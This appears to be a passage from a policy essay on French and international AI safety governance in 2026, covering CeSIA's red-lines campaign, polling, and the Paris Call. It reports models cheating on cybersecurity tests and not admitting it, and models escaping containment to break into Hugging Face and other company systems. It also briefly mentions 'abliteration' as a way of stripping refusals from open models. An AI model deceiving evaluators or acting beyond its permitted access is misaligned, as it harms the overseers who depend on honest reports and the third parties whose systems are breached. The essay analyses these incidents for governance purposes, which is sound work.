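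The word "capable" also matters, because if the law banned only the act, regulators could step in only once a system had escaped. Banning the ability means testing for it, so the rule must specify what tools and internet access the model gets, how many attempts it has, and whether testers turn off its safeguards. Testers must also be able to trust the results. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises, and that the models did not always admit it when asked.

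A testable version might forbid the release of any model that, with its safeguards off, copies itself to an outside machine without permission even once in 1,000 attempts. By the arithmetic above, a model that never did so would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 0.3% under those test conditions. That is far from one in a billion, but regulators could check it, so nobody would have to trust the developer's verdict.

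Negotiators would need to treat the clause on self-improvement separately. Developers already use models to write code for later models, so negotiators would have to decide how large an improvement counts as "significant" and how much human involvement makes it authorised.

### Verification and research

The organisers expect enforcement at several levels. A treaty would harmonise the rules so that companies could not escape them by moving abroad. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would set common methods for audits and check compliance independently.

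An AI model is harder for inspectors to track than uranium because it is a file that someone can copy. *Treaty-Following AI* identifies two obstacles to agreements on advanced AI: states may find the necessary monitoring unpalatable, and they could easily exploit legal loopholes. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, also acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble telling benign AI activity from dangerous activity.

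The campaign's organisers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that states can agree in times of distrust. The chemical convention has a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The biological convention has no such body, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it, which shows why the organisers are right to insist on verification as well as agreement.

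Some bans would block more useful research than others. In CIVICUS's interview *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang, who works for the non-profit AI4NGO and supports the Call, presents red lines as a way to prevent catastrophic misuse without stifling innovation. That is easy to accept for a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions, because no laboratory needs to do that. But safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study the result, and a ban on developing such systems would stop them unless it included an exemption. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such an exemption, which allows small quantities of the most dangerous agents for research and protection.

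The demand for proof raises a more serious difficulty. Segerie and Russell want developers who cannot show that a system will stay within the red lines to redesign it. If developers cannot show this for today's language models, as seems likely, a strict rule would keep those models off the market. Segerie and Russell accept that this would require new designs, and argue that the level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, not on what developers can manage. But the campaign also promises that red lines will let safe innovation continue. To keep that promise for current models, regulators would have to accept weaker evidence than proof, such as a pass mark in a demanding test.

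CeSIA's approach is narrower than some alternatives because the Call contains no general cap on training or research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), by contrast, describes a draft agreement that would monitor or prohibit training runs above set thresholds and restrict research in sensitive areas.

### A model treaty

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model treaty on advanced AI, drafted with more than 25 specialists in international governance. CeSIA worked on the treaty's red lines. As examples of what the treaty should ban everywhere, it gives autonomous cyberweapons, help with developing weapons of mass destruction, and the circumvention of human control. This list is narrower than the one that accompanies the Call and leaves out impersonation and social scoring.

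CeSIA presents the model treaty as the next step after the Call, since prohibitions achieve little without a system to enforce them. Readers can assemble their own version from the components and download it. This helps diplomats compare options, but it also postpones the hard choices, because two governments could start from the same model and end up with quite different texts.

### How much support there is

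CeSIA also argues that the French public agrees with it. It commissioned a survey from the polling company OpinionWay and published the results in spring 2026, in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*. Only 8% of respondents wanted to accelerate the development of AI in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it strongly or pause it temporarily. When asked what the priority for AI should be, 62% chose "safety, rights and ethics" and 21% chose "performance and innovation". Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights.

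CeSIA's article does not state the survey's sample size or dates, which makes the figures harder to assess. The headline leaves out the half of respondents who wanted neither acceleration nor a strong slowdown or pause. The wording of the questions also matters. The question about priorities set safety against innovation, although many people want both, and few people would readily oppose a ban on things that threaten human life.

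Elabe, another French pollster, offered a middle option when it surveyed 1,503 adults for the Hauts-de-France region on 1 and 2 June 2026. Of these, 46% wanted strong rules even if they slowed innovation, and 43% preferred rules that kept a balance with it, according to Xinhua's *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)* (2026). So the French want regulation, but they are split on how much innovation to give up for it. Besides CeSIA's poll, a Public First survey for Politico also found concern about extreme risks, with 62.3% of French respondents seeing at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, according to Loupia's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (2026).

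To gauge opinion beyond France, CeSIA analysed 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It found that 73% cited safety and nine in ten proposed at least one governance measure. Binding instruments were more popular than voluntary ones, even among industry contributors. CeSIA has published the submissions and supporting quotations online so that others can check its classification.

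These contributors answered a public invitation, described in IISD's *UN calls for inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and people who want new rules have more reason to answer one, so they were not a sample of world opinion. Civil society groups sent the largest share, and more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That balances the usual dominance of Western voices but gives less weight to the countries where most frontier developers are based. A submission can cite safety without supporting a ban, so the preference for binding instruments is better evidence for CeSIA's case than the 73%.

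## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

CeSIA thinks the dangers of AI are close enough to need binding rules. In 2024 the French Artificial Intelligence Commission thought the worst dangers were hypothetical and that gradual progress would leave time to react. Broad support for binding rules does not show that CeSIA is right, but several events in 2026 are relevant evidence.

### How near the danger is

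In spring 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model. According to CeSIA's *Téléphone rouge*, the model found, without human help, thousands of unknown security flaws in the operating systems and browsers that most people use. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave access to about twenty companies. CeSIA welcomed the precaution but warned that competitors would soon publish something similar. About two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which experts rated as equally capable.

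Britain's AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber operations the best models could complete alone was doubling every five months, or growing about fivefold in a year. The newest models that spring were already ahead of the trend, and could finish work that takes an experienced expert several hours. A government that spends a year drafting a rule would therefore apply it to much more capable systems than those it had in mind.

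ANSSI has pointed out that the same skill helps defenders. CeSIA accepts this but objects to the resulting dependence on a few companies that both produce the threat and supply the tools to protect against it. The government makes a similar argument about relying on foreign models.

Criminals have started to use these abilities. Google says it stopped the first criminal operation in which hackers used an AI model to find and exploit a way round two-factor authentication. Researchers at Stanford and MIT showed that ordinary chatbots could help someone make lethal pathogens and plan an attack with them. Their demonstration undermines the AI Commission's earlier claim that a model was no more useful for this than a search engine, although it does not establish how far a novice would get in a real laboratory.

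Loss of control is harder to judge. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, discussed two sets of incidents in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). In the first, which he dated to 9–13 July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. In the second, several versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without authorisation and tried to send out malicious code under false identities, although they were supposed to have no internet access. Barrot concluded that models can act outside the limits their designers intended, and called them "a very real threat" when they do.

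Barrot stops short of predicting catastrophe but accepts the mechanism that worries CeSIA. This conclusion is also very different from the talk of science fiction at the 2025 summit.

The OpenAI incident is good evidence that containment can fail and that a model may break into other people's computers to complete a task. It is much weaker evidence that a model would resist correction or try to stay free of human control, because the models were trying to get the answers to an exercise. Still, a developer that cannot contain a model with such a narrow aim has little reason to expect to contain a more capable one.

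The AI Commission's confidence also depended on evaluators noticing trouble early. The AI Security Institute found models cheating in its cybersecurity exercises, and according to CeSIA, the models did not always admit it. This makes it less certain that evaluators would notice trouble in time.

French public bodies have mostly treated the problem as one of national security. On 14 October Macron devoted a whole defence council to AI, placing it alongside nuclear weapons and space, according to Loupia's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (2026). Yet the bill that would impose cybersecurity duties on French companies was still waiting for a full debate in the National Assembly, almost two years after the EU's deadline. INESIA's programme also emphasises security. ANSSI describes the institute's work on agents and its work on cybersecurity in the same words, as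 measuring how far a model can contribute to an attack. That may be an editing slip, but it leaves unclear how much INESIA studies agents that misbehave without an attacker.

Better tests, such as comparing what novices achieve with and without a model, could settle much of the argument about misuse. They would have to take place before release, with the safeguards off. On loss of control, both sides mainly lack a full record of what has already gone wrong. Barrot thinks it would be naive to assume that governments know of every incident. Without that record, a year with few reported incidents could mean either that models are safer or that companies are disclosing less.

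### What the rules cost

Industry complains that Europe regulates too much. CeSIA reported that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, told the National Assembly in spring 2026 that European rules were too "heavy". But he also warned at the same hearing of unemployment caused by AI and inflation driven by its demand for energy.

CeSIA replies that regulation cannot explain why Europe fell behind, because the AI Act did not exist when ChatGPT came out and the European Commission could not penalise developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. CeSIA is largely right about the past. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, so investors knew that some law was coming, but the gaps in capital and large technology companies that worried the AI Commission were much older. However, the Act could still make those gaps harder to close, and CeSIA's reply does not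 address this.

CeSIA also argues that the Act will not slow adoption, because it imposes nothing on users and its obligations reach only a handful of leading developers. This fairly describes the duties for models with systemic risk, but it is wrong about the Act as a whole, which also places duties on companies that sell high-risk systems and on organisations that use them. A firm that makes recruitment software can reasonably complain about its own paperwork, even though OpenAI's safety duties cost the firm nothing. The Digital Omnibus delayed the duties on such firms but left the frontier duties in place, so any savings from the delay do not show how much frontier safety costs.

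CeSIA's third reply is that the rules apply to foreign and European developers alike. This removes the most obvious unfairness within the European market, since an American company cannot undercut Mistral by skipping the assessment. But the same rules can burden smaller developers more. If an assessment cost €10 million, it would take 1% of revenue from a developer earning €1 billion and 0.1% from one earning €10 billion. A foreign company can also launch elsewhere before Europe, which is less attractive for a company whose main customers are European.

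These points support helping smaller developers with the cost of testing, perhaps through a public institute. They do little to support exempting them, because a dangerous model is no safer when a small company makes it. Mistral itself signed the Paris Call in November, whose signatories agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Asking for predictable rules is different from asking for deregulation, and repeated changes to the law make the rules less predictable.

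Mensch's remark, as reported, included no figure, and CeSIA's belief that the frontier rules will not slow adoption is also a judgement. Testing these claims would require data on how much each developer spends on the systemic-risk duties, how many months later its models reach Europe than the United States, and whether either figure changes now that the Commission can impose fines. Enforcement may be light. Six MEPs from across the political spectrum wrote to the Commission in spring 2026 that its AI Office had too few staff and too little money for its tasks. If they are right, the rules may cost companies less than industry fears and also protect the public less than CeSIA hopes.

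### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. He announced afterwards that they had all made commitments on three priorities. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists these as independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

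The agreed text, published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is far more specific about danger than the declaration of February 2025. It covers misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as "model misalignment, including loss of control".

Macron's summary makes the commitments sound firmer than they are. In the full version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository. But developers promise to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On alerts, the signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and will explore whether a new mechanism would help. Governments recognise that the law needs to clarify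 who is responsible for large-scale damage, but do not say who should be. Their promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers is more definite.

The shutdown clause is the most concrete part. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". That wording fits the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal tests. The clause is voluntary, but it resembles one of the example red lines that accompany CeSIA's Global Call, a ban on systems that people could not shut down immediately.

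The text has two large gaps. Developers promise to be able to stop a model, but the text does not specify when they must do so. The promise also covers only operations within their control, which excludes an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, or a copy that has got out. The developers among the signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing an open model so that it stops refusing requests, but make no definite commitment to address it.

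Enforcement depends on national law. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This adds a public promise to duties that already carry fines in the EU, but it gives companies nothing to comply with in countries without such standards. The Paris Call sets up no inspectorate and contains no penalties, deadlines or common limits on risk. The word "verification" seems to have been added late, since the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it from a list of urgent priorities where the French and Dutch versions include it.

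France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed on the first day. The next day's Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The British signature is significant because the UK had refused to sign the 2025 declaration, partly on the grounds that it avoided hard questions about national security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

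CeSIA thought the Paris Call lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other safety organisations endorsed it. The Prime Minister of Canada lists four civil-society backers, including SaferAI and Bengio's LawZero but not CeSIA. Bengio had also supported the Global Call, so someone can want prohibitions and still think the Paris Call worth having.

The record of the past year mostly supports CeSIA. Under pressure from competitors, Anthropic dropped its promise never to train or deploy a new model without sufficient safety measures, as CeSIA reported in February 2026. Anthropic did keep its limits on Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.5 removed much of the benefit within weeks, so a voluntary limit can fail even when the company keeps it. Barrot himself noted that the summer's incidents happened after OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to making their models more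 secure.

A supporter of the Paris Call could answer that a text with penalties would have attracted fewer companies and taken years, and that shared methods of evaluation have to exist before anyone can enforce a limit. The second point is good, since a ban without an agreed test is hard to apply. But it justifies the Paris Call as preparation for binding rules, which the signatories did not commit to writing. The Call's value will become clearer if developers publish evaluations that embarrass them, or report a serious incident before outsiders discover it. A developer stopping a valuable model on an independent evaluator's advice would be stronger evidence.

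### What France can do without Washington

More than 80 countries sent delegations to the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but they agreed on little. The final statement set out seven principles, called "chakras", each with a reminder that the related initiatives were voluntary and not legally binding. CeSIA attributes part of this weakness to the Trump administration. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the summit that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

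American companies took a different view. Within days of the summit, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each spoke in favour of some international oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a treaty with verification, signed by China, was possible. A company risks little by making such statements while its government is blocking the treaty, but they make it harder to argue that the industry would never accept one.

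The US government has since become more interested in controlling frontier models, mostly on its own terms. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two "AI superpowers" would start talks, including on how to keep the strongest models out of the wrong hands. The White House showed developers a draft order that would let federal agencies examine advanced models for up to 90 days before release, then postponed the order for fear of overregulation. In the summer it launched Gold Eagle, a programme to find and fix security flaws in frontier models. CeSIA expected the programme to let the administration decide who gets early access to the most powerful models. Bessent joined Macron's meeting in November, but the United States did not sign.

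This trend is awkward for France, because an evaluator in Paris needs access to a model before release, and under such a system Washington might decide whether to grant it. China is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to its best models too. It has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which may produce its own standards. Twenty-nine countries have joined, including Russia and Brazil.

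France does have some means of acting. Through the EU, it can help enforce rules on any developer that wants to sell in Europe. As president of the UN Security Council in September, it convened a meeting on AI on the 23rd, soon after the incidents. Two chief executives appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI in person and Amodei by video. Barrot calls the meeting the first stage of an effort to regulate AI internationally that will take time but is "irreversible". However, the United States and China, as permanent members of the Council, can each veto a binding resolution.

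France also held the G7 presidency in 2026 and said it wanted to work towards a global consensus on AI safety. The Paris Call cites the G7's AI meeting in Evian as part of its groundwork, and the call's signatories are a rough measure of how far that consensus had spread. By 10 November, France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom had signed, but the other three G7 members, Germany, Italy and the United States, had not.

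American reluctance explains only part of this. On 21 September, von der Leyen and the leaders of more than 20 countries had called for advanced AI to remain under human control, in a declaration issued by the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. They asked for safety tests before deployment and independent evaluation, and proposed studying an international oversight mechanism. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that Germany, Spain and the Netherlands signed but France did not, and cautioned that a missing signature is not the same as opposition. Seven weeks later France was promoting its own text with much the same aims, so it may have preferred to lead. Europe ended up with two overlapping declarations, each with its own list of signatories.

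A coalition of middle powers, countries with large economies but no lead in frontier AI, could be useful to both CeSIA and the government. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) presents a blueprint by Bengio and others for such a coalition to develop advanced AI jointly. It warns that countries without their own frontier models or the hardware to train them must choose between "dependence and weakness". Two of the forum's directors co-signed the accompanying call.

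The blueprint is closer to the government's position than to CeSIA's because its immediate purpose is to build a shared model. That model would give these countries expertise and bargaining power, but it would also add a competitor to a race that CeSIA thinks nobody stands to win with current safety guarantees. The same countries could instead agree on common conditions for entering their markets, without Washington's permission. This would work only if leading developers complied rather than withdrew from those markets. The EU is now testing this approach, but it has had enforcement powers for only a few months.

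### How far the official line has moved

The government has changed how it describes the danger more than how it proposes to address it. In 2026 its foreign minister raised the issue of rogue models at the Security Council, and its president signed a document that covers loss of control and biological weapons, both missing from the 2025 declaration. CeSIA had argued for recognising these dangers since before the Paris summit, although the incidents probably did more than any campaign to bring this about.

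Macron also accepts bans in some cases. The day after the Paris Call, Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026) reported his support for such a ban while France was drawing up a charter to protect its citizens from AI. This ban would restrict particular uses, so it fits the old French principle of regulating uses rather than models. For frontier models, he has still asked for evaluation, alerts and accountability.

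On 3 December Macron again urged Europe to put more public and private money into AI to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). He also warned companies against replacing junior staff with language models. His push for investment is consistent with the Paris Call, whose signatories describe their ambition as laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption" and so treat safety as a condition for spreading AI widely. CeSIA would also accept safe adoption, but it wants some systems never to reach the market, and Macron has not said what test result would justify blocking a system.

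His successor may have to answer that, since Macron cannot stand again in 2027. Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026) reported on 4 December that candidates broadly agree France must prepare for economic and social upheaval from AI, but disagree about technological sovereignty and Europe's role. The AI Commission's 2024 report covered the same themes. The election outcome still matters for frontier safety, because a president who weakened Europe's role would also weaken the only binding rules France has for frontier models. CeSIA sees an opportunity in its OpinionWay poll, which found opposition to faster AI development among supporters of parties across the political spectrum.
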